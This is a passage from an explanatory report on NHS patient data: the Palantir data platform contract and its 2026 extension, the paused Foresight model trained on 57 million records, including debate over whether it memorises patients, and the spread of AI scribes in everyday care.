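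The tender was a clear improvement on 2015, when the trust and UCL asked DeepMind to build a system. But a tender does not remove the advantage of a company that is already doing the work. At a Health and Social Care Committee hearing in June 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the Labour MP Ben Coleman accused Palantir of winning public contracts with low bids and free advice, after which its customers could not easily leave. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, did not dispute this, but said the question was whether the platform was delivering for patients and taxpayers. Earlier in the hearing she had said that the government looked for capable British companies before the tender and found none.

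Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, gave the committee a reason to doubt that Palantir was the only option. The regional health board had built its own system from several suppliers' components. Hennessy said this system could do everything the platform did for such a board and also included GP records. But he distinguished a board's planning work from the daily running of a hospital, and hospitals in Greater Manchester do use the platform.

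### What happens to the records

*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026), describes the platform as a layer on top of existing systems. Without it, someone booking an operation may have to open one system to find out what the patient needs and another to find a free theatre. The platform shows both together. It does not copy everything into one central database, and the hospital's own record system remains the main clinical record.

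Each hospital trust and integrated care board (the body that plans and pays for care in an area) has its own separate version of the platform and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version, and Palantir is a processor for all of them. When local organisations send data to the national version, the system removes names, NHS numbers and other details that identify patients.

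A hospital's own version has to identify patients, because staff use it to book operations and plan discharges. This use is much closer to direct care than the Streams transfer was, since most of these patients are waiting for treatment or already in hospital.

The national data opt-out gives patients little control over the platform. Under its general rules, it would not stop a hospital from using the platform to schedule surgery or NHS England from analysing de-identified figures. A patient who objects to Palantir cannot use the opt-out to exclude the company from their hospital care.

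It is also unclear how freely the hospitals chose the platform. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that it "has not been formally mandated", according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026). But NHS England had said in its October 2025 planning guidance that trusts should adopt it. Ayub Bhayat, the official in charge of the programme, confirmed the word "should" to the committee, and said NHS England had since told trusts they could keep better local tools. A trust that adopted the platform under this guidance is legally the data controller, but it may be answering for a decision that national officials made.

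### What the contract allows Palantir to do

The restrictions on the supplier are much tighter than in 2015. According to NHS England, Palantir's only right is to provide the platform to NHS users. It may not sell or market NHS data, even if anonymised, or use the data to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model. Its staff and contractors outside the United Kingdom may not access personal data on the platform.

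| | Streams agreement, 2015 | Platform contract, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of supplier | The trust and UCL approached DeepMind | Open tender |
| Purpose | Kidney alerts, and analytics for many other illnesses | Services for NHS users |
| Supplier's own use of data | Google UK could anonymise records for research with ethics approval | None, and no training of AI models |
| Publication | Released after a freedom of information request | A version on Contracts Finder, the government's public register |

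If NHS England enforces these terms, they address the main commercial worry about Streams, which was that DeepMind could use patients' data to build something else. They do not stop Palantir from learning from the work. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP who had studied the contract, told the committee that it left Palantir's "know-how" entirely with the company. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, thought Palantir would already have gained valuable knowledge of how hospitals work and which questions they use their data to answer. The company can use that knowledge in its next bid without taking any patient records.

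### Who could see identifiable records

The most serious failure of accountability so far concerns how records reach the national version. They pass through an area called the National Data Integration Tenant, where they can still identify patients. In spring 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that NHS England had stopped requiring engineers, including outside contractors, to get permission for each project there and had given them administrator access instead. Wrigley told MPs that Palantir staff could now look at the data whenever they wanted, without giving a reason.

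Gill denied this. She said everyone with access needed a legitimate purpose, and that the system limited how long access lasted and logged what each person did. Bhayat added that NHS England renewed contractors' access every three months. Gill said in a written answer on 1 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), that NHS England had assessed in detail what access the platform needed to run safely.

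But Gill also apologised. NHS England had written in its data protection impact assessment that its own staff would have access, when it should have written that authorised users and support staff would. Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reported that NHS England had also given incorrect information to the National Data Guardian (NDG). Gill called this a documentation error that had not changed who could see the data. Later in the hearing she said it was "not a mistake" but a clarification, and then that the mistake was only in the language.

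The error matters even if the safeguards worked as she described. An impact assessment is supposed to show who will handle people's records, and many patients would want to know about outside contractors. The Royal Free had made a similar mistake in 2016, when it first said that DeepMind would receive no identifiable data.

The National Data Guardian (NDG) was better placed than in 2015. Caldicott first questioned the Streams deal after the press had exposed it. *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) gave her successor Nicola Byrne's public advice on concerns about the platform in August 2023, before NHS England had chosen a supplier. Even so, Byrne's scrutiny depended on NHS England's account of its own system. The access logs have the same weakness, because a separate team within NHS England audits them. When Wrigley asked whether NHS England was therefore auditing itself, Bhayat said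 it was and called this normal.

### Evidence of benefit

Ministers have defended the platform mainly by pointing to its results. According to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), Baroness Merron told the Lords in March 2026 that the platform had enabled nearly 100,000 extra operations, taken more than 600,000 patients off waiting lists and cut unnecessary bed days by 15%. Gill repeated the claim about operations to the committee in June.

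These figures come from comparing hospitals before and after they began using the platform, with no control group. Foxglove quotes a warning about the operations figure from NHS England's methods page: "we cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect". Foxglove could not find this warning in copies of the page from early 2026. Hospitals were recovering from the pandemic in these years, so many would have done more operations anyway.

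Hennessy explained why the waiting-list figure can also be misleading. When a hospital puts its list into a better system, staff find people who have died, have already been treated or no longer need treatment. Removing them makes the list shorter and more accurate, but the remaining patients may not be seen any sooner. He said organisations that had relied on spreadsheets clearly benefited, while those with good systems gained less.

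The Health Foundation (2026), a health research charity, studied OPTICA, one of the platform's tools, which helps staff plan when patients can leave hospital. It found no measurable improvement in discharges at the trusts that used the tool. The charity sent its analysis to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for government statistics, noting that its findings differed sharply from the claims on NHS England's website.

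The watchdog had already looked into complaints from journalists and the public about how NHS England presented its figures. Foxglove's *Ministers must correct record on NHS Palantir claims after stats watchdog criticism* quotes the watchdog's July 2026 conclusion that figures cited by ministers should be communicated in "a clear, accurate manner". The platform may still be useful. Bhayat told MPs that NHS England had used it to set up a meningitis B vaccination programme within weeks, and that a cancer tool had already helped 94,000 patients. But that count does not show how the patients would have fared without the tool.

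Streams, a much smaller project, had a stronger evaluation because it included a comparison hospital. NHS England did not award Imperial College Projects the contract to evaluate the national data platform until February 2026, nearly two years after the supply contract began. The final report is due in 2029.

### Objections to Palantir

Many critics support a shared platform but object to Palantir running it. Foxglove cites the company's support for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military. Doctors' Association UK (DAUK) also objects to giving a US company such a large role in essential NHS systems. DAUK's *Palantir* (2026) quotes committee member David Nicholl as saying that patients must be able to trust that the NHS handles their information in their interests.

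Gill told the committee that the NHS could not choose suppliers by "political preference or opinion", and that what mattered was NHS control of the data. This is a reasonable rule for awarding a contract, since a public body has to treat bidders fairly, but it is a weaker answer on trust, which affects whether the platform works. According to a *Guardian* report that an MP raised at the hearing, civil servants had warned the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to extend the platform and to include GP data.

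Caldicott had judged the Royal Free by what its patients would reasonably expect. In October 2026, Byrne applied a similar idea to the choice of supplier, advising the government to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when it evaluates companies that handle health data (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). She supported the platform's aims and did not recommend keeping or dropping Palantir. Although her post was statutory, she could not compel a decision.

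MPs focused on the difficulty of changing supplier. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector depended on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". It asked ministers to let the contract end in 2027. NHS England responds to such concerns by saying that it committed to only three years at first, can export its data at any time and owns the tools it has commissioned.

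### The decision of November 2026

The contract was due to end in March 2027 unless the government extended it. On 16 November 2026 James Frith, who had replaced Gill as minister, told MPs that it would continue until March 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The government will begin a new tender in the second half of 2027, with an emphasis on open standards and more room for British technology.

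Palantir may not be leaving, although headlines presented the decision as the end of its contract. Foreign firms can bid in the new tender, and Frith did not say whether Palantir would be allowed to. The company called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain. According to Hegarty, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs on the morning of the announcement about how the company would use the two years to position itself for future contracts.

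Ministers said that patients needed continuity of care. The *Financial Times* had reported that an official review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. That was probably true by November, but it was predictable. Bhayat told MPs that the previous procurement had taken more than 15 months from the full business case. To have a new supplier by March 2027, NHS England would therefore have had to start by about December 2025. In June 2026 it was still reviewing the contract, and Bhayat would not say whether a replacement could be ready in time. The contract allowed the government to leave after three years, but by the time it decided, it was too late to replace Palantir by the end of the term.

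Foxglove objected that Palantir did not have to be replaced by March 2027. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), the group pointed out that the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. Palantir could therefore have stayed involved until March 2029, just as it can under the extension. Letting the contract end would have committed the government to leaving, whereas the extension keeps open two further one-year options, which could take the contract to March 2031.

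### What leaving would involve

NHS England owns the common data model, a set of agreed definitions that lets hospitals describe a patient, a bed or a date in the same way. It also owns the tools it has commissioned or built. Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the commercial product the platform runs on.

Hennessy compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has its own safety deposit box. A hospital that leaves can take the contents of its box, but not some of the vault's tools that it used to make them. Staff would know what they had built, but might not fully understand the tools they had used. He agreed that organisations with few digital systems before the platform were most at risk of being stuck with it. These organisations have also gained the most from it.

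Rob Thompson, the chief technology officer for the health department and NHS England, told MPs that a changeover usually takes one to three years. Developers would have to stop adding to the old platform while the new one caught up, which would delay benefits to hospitals. Gill responded to worries about lock-in by saying the Homes for Ukraine scheme had already left Palantir. But 139 trusts were using the NHS platform by June 2026, so leaving it would be much harder. Yeovil hospital, by contrast, could simply decline Google's contract for Streams when it came up.

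A controller also needs staff who understand the system well enough to instruct its processor. NHS England says it has trained its own engineers, who run many of the national tools. But the government is cutting staff at NHS England and the integrated care boards. Hennessy said his field had lost people it needed through redundancy, and Bhayat accepted there would be fewer staff. Losing those skills would make the NHS more dependent on Palantir, even if the contract were well drafted.

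The government's timetable for 2029 is also tight. Frith expects the new procurement to take 18 months. If it starts in July 2027, it would finish around January 2029, two months before the extension runs out. If it starts that December, it would finish around June 2029, three months after the extension runs out, and the winner would still have to move the hospitals across. The day after the announcement, a coalition that includes DAUK called for the government to draw up an exit plan now, without waiting to choose a new supplier. Unless ministers do so, they may use the same argument for keeping Palantir in 2029 that they used in 2026.

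## 2025 to 2026: Foresight, a model trained on national records

NHS England's contract bars Palantir from training AI models on patient data, but in the same years NHS England let university researchers train one on the records of nearly everyone in England. Their model, Foresight, predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. UCL and King's College London announced it on 7 May 2025. NHS England paused the project on 29 May, after GPs objected that the health service had collected their patients' data only for work on Covid-19. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, so no company held a copy of the records, whereas DeepMind had held one for Streams. Unlike Streams, Foresight also raised the question of whether a trained model can retain patients' records.

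### How Foresight predicts

The method is older than the national project. *Foresight* (2022) describes software that picks out the illnesses, drugs and procedures in clinicians' notes, turns each into a standard code, and forecasts which codes will come next. Five clinicians tested it by making up patients and judging its forecasts. According to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the work, the team tried this earlier version at two London trusts, King's College Hospital and South London and Maudsley.

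The national version used only coded records and no notes. It worked in four steps:

1. The researchers took each person's linked records, with a pseudonym in place of the name and NHS number, and put the coded events in order.
2. They turned each event into a token, one item from a fixed vocabulary of about 40,000 diagnoses, operations, medications and other events. Other tokens recorded facts that do not change, the calendar time and the patient's age.
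3. During training, the model read the start of a history and gave every possible next token a probability. The software then adjusted the model to raise the probability of the event that had really happened.
4. To make a forecast, the model picked a next event according to its probabilities, added it to the history and repeated the process.

The usual measure of error in the third step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the event that actually happened. If that probability is 0.25, the error is −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39, and at 0.5 the error falls to 0.69.

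Each run of the fourth step produces one possible future, so the researchers run it many times. A hypothetical patient might be a man of 64 with diabetes and a recent hospital admission for Covid-19. If 80 of his 1,000 simulated futures include a heart attack within a year, his estimated risk is 8%. The researchers can use the same futures to estimate his risk of a stroke, a fall or a cancer diagnosis. Foresight can estimate the risk of anything in its vocabulary, whereas Streams could only check one blood test for one condition.

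*NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that Foresight used Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to use, and that Meta had no access to patient data. Llama 2 was built to predict fragments of text, but Foresight's vocabulary consists of medical events, so the researchers probably reused Llama 2's design more than anything it had learned from text.

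Published counts of the training data differ. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and more than 10 billion events, from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a research poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. They say nobody had trained such a model before because researchers had rarely had large computers and national records in the same place. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power inside the secure environment. According to NHS England, neither company could see the data, the model or its results, and the records and trained model had to stay inside that environment.

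### Permission for Covid research

In 2020 NHS Digital, which then ran the national data systems, began collecting GP records for work on the pandemic. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, describes this dataset as the whole coded GP history of every patient in England, except those who had opted out through their GP. medConfidential says NHS Digital collected it only for Covid-19 purposes.

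NHS Digital shared the data with a group of universities under a programme on heart disease and Covid-19. The programme was led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The health minister Baroness Merron explained the approvals in two written answers of June 2025, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. An independent group reviewed the data-sharing agreement on eight dates between 2020 and 2022, and an advisory group of GPs considered it twice. Neither group looked at individual projects, which were approved by a board run by the programme. Merron said no project could go ahead unless NHS England's representative on the board agreed.

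Foresight was project CCU078 on the programme's list, so it had an approval that NHS England could have refused, whereas nobody outside the Royal Free could have refused the Streams transfer. But the outside reviewers did their work between 2020 and 2022 on an agreement for Covid research, and none of them considered a generative model. Foresight began in 2023, according to medConfidential.

GPs learned of the project from the publicity. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) was "very surprised and extremely concerned" and wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. David Wrigley, deputy chair of the association's GP committee in England, told Pulse that doctors did not know whether the correct processes had been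 followed. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs, as data controllers, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

It is hard to say whether Foresight was within that scope. Its official title was "a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the pandemic affected almost every kind of care. Researchers need more than infection records to study, for example, how many heart attacks resulted from cancelled appointments. But the announcement in May 2025 described a tool that might predict hospital admissions, heart attacks or new diagnoses and, according to medConfidential, hardly mentioned Covid-19. NHS England's case study lists work beyond Covid-19 only as a future aim. medConfidential says officials added the emphasis on Covid after the complaints.

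The researchers could choose to use Foresight only for Covid, but that limit is hard to enforce because the model was trained to predict all 40,000 kinds of event. The 2015 Streams agreement had a similar weakness, since it covered analytics for almost any illness. Foresight's breadth was in the model itself, so a narrower contract could have restricted its use but not what it had learned.

### The pause and the investigations

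The joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project. According to medConfidential, NHS England also stopped letting the programme approve its own projects and sent the pending ones to its independent Advisory Group for Data. On 12 June the group declined to support most of them. It later accepted eight after the researchers rewrote their applications, but warned that any published results must serve Covid purposes.

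Reviews of Foresight have mostly stayed private. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) heard an update on the project in a confidential session on 7 August. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it.

The ICO does not appear to have published a decision. The only detailed account of the outcome is medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile post written after August 2026. According to the post, HDR UK told the ICO that NHS England had made all the decisions about access, and the ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller. The post says the ICO also accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance. It adds that the ICO found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules, but it mentions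 no penalty.

medConfidential thinks the ICO was wrong about HDR UK. It points out that the researchers' own paper directs anyone who wants the data to an HDR UK email address, and credits an HDR UK scientist with coordinating approvals. This is weak evidence, because an organisation can handle applications without deciding what the data are for. Merron's answers are harder to reconcile with the reported finding. She said that the agreement let "the data controllers under that agreement" approve access for individual projects, which suggests that several organisations shared the role. medConfidential says the official register lists many universities as controllers but omits HDR UK. Patients of the Royal Free could at least find out that their hospital was the controller. A patient in Foresight's training data would have struggled to identify who had decided to use their record.

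NHS England had not lifted the pause when medConfidential published its post. The group says the researchers never submitted Foresight for independent review, and that a new government direction in 2026 allowed uses of the pandemic GP data beyond Covid-19. A similar project might now have a clearer legal basis, but the direction came three years after Foresight began.

### The preprint of August 2026

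In August 2026, current and former HDR UK researchers posted a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, about the project. In passages that medConfidential quotes, they wrote that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, which they called Foresight-E, including one on the full training dataset. They had used it to predict direct and indirect Covid-19 outcomes for test patients and had calculated overall measures of accuracy, but had not asked NHS England to check those figures and release them from the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the preprint therefore contains no results.

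The preprint shows that it was technically possible to train a model on national records and produce forecasts with it. It gives no evidence that the forecasts were accurate, better than existing risk scores, or likely to help a patient. The researchers acknowledged that real use would need "rigorous evaluation in real-world clinical settings".

medConfidential argues that this leaves the 2025 publicity without support. The researchers, it says, should produce checked results, admit that the announcement had no basis, or admit that somebody had seen results that had not passed the checks. The charge is fair against NHS England's case study, which states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery". It is weaker against the May announcement, where the researchers wrote that the model was still in training and described what it could do one day. The researchers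 were also entitled to look at results inside the environment, and the earlier trials at two hospital trusts gave them some reason for optimism. Still, two cabinet ministers praised the project in public when nobody outside the environment could have checked whether it worked.

The other main charge concerns the word "de-identified". The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* described records "from which personal information has been stripped away", and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the data anonymised. medConfidential replies that NHS England only replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym, and quotes ICO guidance that pseudonymised data are still personal data.

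Its example is a woman who has given birth three times. The data no longer include her children's dates of birth, but they keep the dates of her own maternity care. By a simple estimate, the roughly 1,880 days between November 2018 and December 2023 allow around 350 million ways to place three births at least ten months apart. Even if 100,000 women had three births in that period, the odds that any particular woman shared all three dates with another would be about 1 in 3,500. Anyone who knew the dates and could search the records would find her and everything else linked to her pseudonym.

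This means that data protection law applied to the training. It does not show that anyone searched for her, which the rules of the environment forbid. medConfidential says, however, that NHS England treated the processing as involving no personal data, in which case patients would have had no data protection rights over it.

The researchers' defence rests mainly on who controlled the data and on the benefit of using all of it. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* stresses that the model and the records stayed under NHS control. The case study also says that members of the public helped approve and shape the research. These safeguards were much stronger than those for Streams, where the public was not involved before the data transfer. They protected against theft and misuse, but could not resolve the GPs' objection that the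 purpose was wrong.

### Whether a model remembers patients

A model memorises a record when it can reproduce details that it could not have worked out from general patterns. If Foresight predicts a common diabetes drug after a diagnosis of diabetes, it has learned a general medical pattern. But if it is given the first part of one woman's history and correctly predicts a rare disorder that nothing in that part suggested, it has probably memorised her record.

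Researchers test for memorisation in a few ways. They can prompt the model with part of a record and see whether it completes the rest. They can also check whether it predicts a record unusually well, which suggests that the record was in the training data. A third method is to add invented patient records to the training data and later check whether the model can reproduce them, which avoids exposing real patients' information.

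Language models memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked like copies. They confirmed that 604 of these, about one in three, came from the training data. Some included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones.

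The results for medical models are less alarming. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on hospital notes in which invented names replaced the deleted ones. Simple methods failed to make the model reveal which patient had which illness, though the researchers warned that better attacks might succeed. It was also harder to extract data from BERT than from a generative model, because BERT was built to fill in missing words rather than write at length.

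*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) is the closest test to Foresight. It examined a public model trained on coded hospital records and found that the model revealed more about a patient when the attacker already knew more. That limits the danger, because someone who already has a dozen of a patient's test results with their dates has probably seen the record. It is less reassuring for people with rare conditions, whose histories stand out after a few events. An abusive former partner might also know enough dates to attempt this.

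*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) extends the concern to software that learns from real patients' records and generates fictitious ones. DeepMind's fictitious patients were safe to use in testing Streams, but records generated this way can be unsafe if the software has memorised real patients' data.

medConfidential says that the Foresight team had made no assessment of how to prove that the model contained no personal data. Its size alone does not settle the matter. Choosing one event from 40,000 takes about 15.3 bits of information, so a plain list of 10 billion events would need:

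10,000,000,000 × 15.3 ÷ 8 ≈ 19 billion bytes, or 19 gigabytes

medConfidential describes the model as several gigabytes in size. A model does not store a list, and it needs much of its capacity for general patterns. But it is not so small compared with the data that memorisation is impossible. Its coding of time might help, since a model that sees years and ages but not exact dates cannot reproduce the dates that identify the mother of three.

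Foresight has not leaked anything, as far as anyone has reported, because it has never left the secure environment. The difficulty would come with use, because staff normally check tables and charts before release and can hide any figure based on too few patients, but they cannot check a model's billions of parameters in this way. medConfidential therefore wants researchers to test models inside the environment and take out only findings, such as which groups benefit from a drug. This would protect patients best but rule out Foresight's main purpose, giving a forecast for a new patient. A compromise would be to leave the model where it is and let hospitals send it questions, with limits on who can ask and how often.

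### When a model is personal data

Regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model counts as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store personal data, because its parameters hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. On this view, a person could exercise rights over a model's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself.

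The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the chance of someone extracting training data, either by attacking the model directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. The Board also said that if a model was trained unlawfully and still contains personal data, the breach can affect whether later use is lawful.

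The Board's opinion does not bind the United Kingdom, but the ICO's guidance on AI is broadly similar. It explains that some models contain personal data by design, because they store training examples, and that others may reveal it under attack. A hospital or developer has to assess case by case whether either applies to a model.

The Board's test is better for health records. Hamburg's argument describes how models store information, but patients are harmed by what other people can extract from a model, and the GPT-2 experiment recovered phone numbers from parameters of the same kind. The Board's test also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Denham did in 2017 when she expected the Royal Free to justify the number of records. Nobody has published evidence that would let Foresight pass the test, so under the Board's approach NHS England would have to treat the model as personal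 data until somebody supplied it.

### How many records are enough

Data protection law limits personal data to what a purpose needs. Testing Streams needed data from a few hundred patients. Training has no such natural limit, because models tend to improve with more data, so every record is necessary if the purpose is to build the best possible model. Real World Data Science (2025) summarises Microsoft research showing that health-record models, like language models, improve predictably with computing power, data and size. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) makes the same claim in its title.

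The Foresight researchers had a more specific argument. Chris Tomlinson, who led the project, said that a model meant to benefit all patients with all conditions "needs to have seen that during training". Consider a disease that affects one person in 100,000:

| People in the training data | Expected patients with the disease |
|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 16 |
| 5.7 million (a tenth of Foresight's total) | 57 |
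| 57 million | 570 |

A model can learn little from 16 people, but for common conditions such as diabetes, a tenth of the population would already supply hundreds of thousands of examples. The argument for using everyone's records therefore holds for rare diseases and small ethnic groups, but is much weaker for the heart attacks and admissions featured in the announcement. Patients with rare diseases are also the ones a model could most easily expose.

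Other models have been built with less data. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* lists earlier models trained on 1.6 million patients (coincidentally the size of the Streams dataset), 28 million and 55 million. Delphi-2M, described in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, was trained to predict disease using data from about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers, who had agreed to take part in research. Its developers tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. But they found that it had picked up biases from its training data, and volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population.

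Minimisation could still have a practical effect if developers had to measure how much extra records improved their models. They would train on 1%, 10% and then all of the data, and report how accurate each version was for each condition and group. NHS England could approve each increase only if the previous one had improved accuracy. The Foresight team trained several versions, so it may already have some of this evidence. Besides including fewer people, developers can use fewer years of history, fewer kinds of event and less precise dates. NHS England instead planned to expand Foresight's data to include clinicians' notes, blood tests, scans and a longer history.

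Federated training instead limits the copying of records. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), each hospital trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. No central body has to collect the data, which would have removed the main objection to Streams. But the finished model has still learned from every patient's records and could have memorised some of them.

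### Opting out after training

Opt-outs gave patients little control over Foresight. People who had opted out through their GP were missing from the GP dataset, but their hospital records came from other sources. NHS England did not apply the national data opt-out, under a pandemic exception. medConfidential accepts the exception as legitimate for Covid work but doubts that Foresight qualified. At the July 2026 rate of 5.69%, about 3.2 million of 57 million people would have a national opt-out. The model was probably trained on the records of some people who had told the NHS not to use them for research.

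A patient's data is harder to remove if they opt out after the model has been trained. NHS England can delete a record from a dataset and confirm that it has gone, but a model has no separate record to delete. Training on each patient's data slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and the other patients' data changes the same parameters. Under the ICO's guidance, if a model contains the person's data, the developer may have to retrain it without that data or delete the model. Researchers are also developing "unlearning", which adjusts a model to behave as if it had never been trained on a record, but it is difficult to prove that this has worked.

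Retraining the model for each objection would be disproportionate. A more practical rule would exclude the records of everyone who had opted out by a published date, and apply later objections the next time the developer trains the model. This would work only if patients heard about the model before that date, but most people whose records trained Foresight could not have known about it until the announcement.

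Large numbers of opt-outs could also make a model worse for the groups who trust the health service least. This is at least as good a reason to ask people first as to override their objections, though researchers sometimes use it to justify overriding them. The GPs' objection led to the Foresight team losing access to all 57 million records, a greater loss than if 3.2 million had been missing.

In July 2025 medConfidential understood that the trained model was in a locked folder in the secure environment. As long as it stays there, NHS England can delete it or have it retrained without particular people's records. If hospitals later receive copies, neither step will be reliable.

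## 2023 to 2026: General-purpose models in everyday care

Foresight was never used in patient care. By the time NHS England paused it, doctors were already using other generative models in their consulting rooms, and the companies that trained those models had not built them for medicine. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, can summarise a contract as easily as a hospital appointment. Software firms have used such models to build AI scribes, which record the conversation between a patient and a clinician and draft the notes. NHS documents also call these tools ambient scribes or ambient voice technology (AVT).

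A scribe handles information about someone who is in the room and receiving care, so it avoids the main defect of the Streams transfer. The same problems arise when a supplier wants to learn from the recordings or a hospital connects an assistant to the records of people who are not present.

### Scribes, office assistants and chatbots

*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an online survey of 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, found that 14% used an AI scribe, 39% planned to start soon and 46% had no plans to. Of those who used one, 86% used Heidi. A year later, clinicians in England were using 27 different scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (Healthwatch England, 2026) notes that NHS organisations have been told to introduce the tools "at pace".

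Some of the purchases are large. Robinson reported in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (July 2026) that NHS England's Midlands region had picked Heidi as its only supplier. Four hospital trusts in south west London are carrying out England's largest purchase and rollout, according to Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality*.

Use seems to be higher in Australia, which also has a public health insurance system. *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) cites a report by the campaign group Digital Rights Watch that more than 40% of Australian doctors use AI scribes. The British survey is a year older and covered only GPs, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

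Microsoft supplies the NHS with email and office software under a national agreement. In October 2025 the government reported that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot AI assistant, with more than 30,000 staff in 90 NHS organisations, saved an average of 43 minutes per person per day. Copilot can search any files and emails the user's account can open, so a spreadsheet of patients saved in the wrong shared folder becomes much easier to find.

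Patients mostly encounter generative AI through the online forms that GP practices use to sort requests. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), one patient complained that GPs had several times missed information entered online, and called the AI summaries dangerous. In a survey of 106 people in Surrey, respondents generally accepted AI for administration but not for questions about their health. The government's 10 Year Health Plan of July 2025 promised an AI assistant in the NHS App. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a symptom at home deals directly with OpenAI, and no NHS body controls the data.

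The government has also signed general agreements with the companies that build the models. It signed memoranda of understanding on using AI in public services with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, when it also announced a partnership with Google Cloud. The two memoranda are not legally binding and did not transfer patient records. In that respect they resemble the 2016 memorandum between the Royal Free and DeepMind, which also left each project to its own contract. The 2025 memoranda matter less to patients than hospitals' contracts with scribe suppliers, because a supplier can send a consultation to a company's model even if that company has no agreement with the NHS.

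### Whether scribes work

The largest British evaluation is *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit of Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. It tested one scribe, TORTUS, at nine NHS sites, including hospitals, a GP surgery, a mental health trust and the London Ambulance Service. At five core sites, observers with a timing app watched clinicians take notes in their usual way and later use the scribe. They sorted each clinician's activity into seven categories, such as typing notes or talking to the patient. At the other four sites, the team relied on surveys and interviews.

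Great Ormond Street Hospital reported that clinicians spent 23.5% more time dealing directly with patients and that appointments were 8.2% shorter, which would take about 1.6 minutes off a 20-minute appointment. The hospital said the study covered more than 17,000 consultations, but observers timed clinicians only at the core sites, so both percentages come from a smaller number.

The study compared the same sites before and after the change in method, and no sites kept the old method throughout. Other changes between the two periods could have affected the results, as could the presence of an observer. The Streams evaluation did include a comparison hospital.

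TORTUS, the supplier, reports bigger gains from one emergency department in the same programme. It says 24 clinicians used the scribe for 4,664 consultations between November 2024 and April 2025. They saw 13.4% more patients per shift, and the time to the first written note fell from 12 minutes to 6. York Health Economics Consortium, an independent group, did the economic modelling.

American studies with comparison groups suggest a smaller effect. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a study of 8,581 clinicians at five institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. The researchers compared the change among adopters with the change among everyone else. Adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of booked appointments:

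13.4 ÷ 480 ≈ 2.8% of the working day

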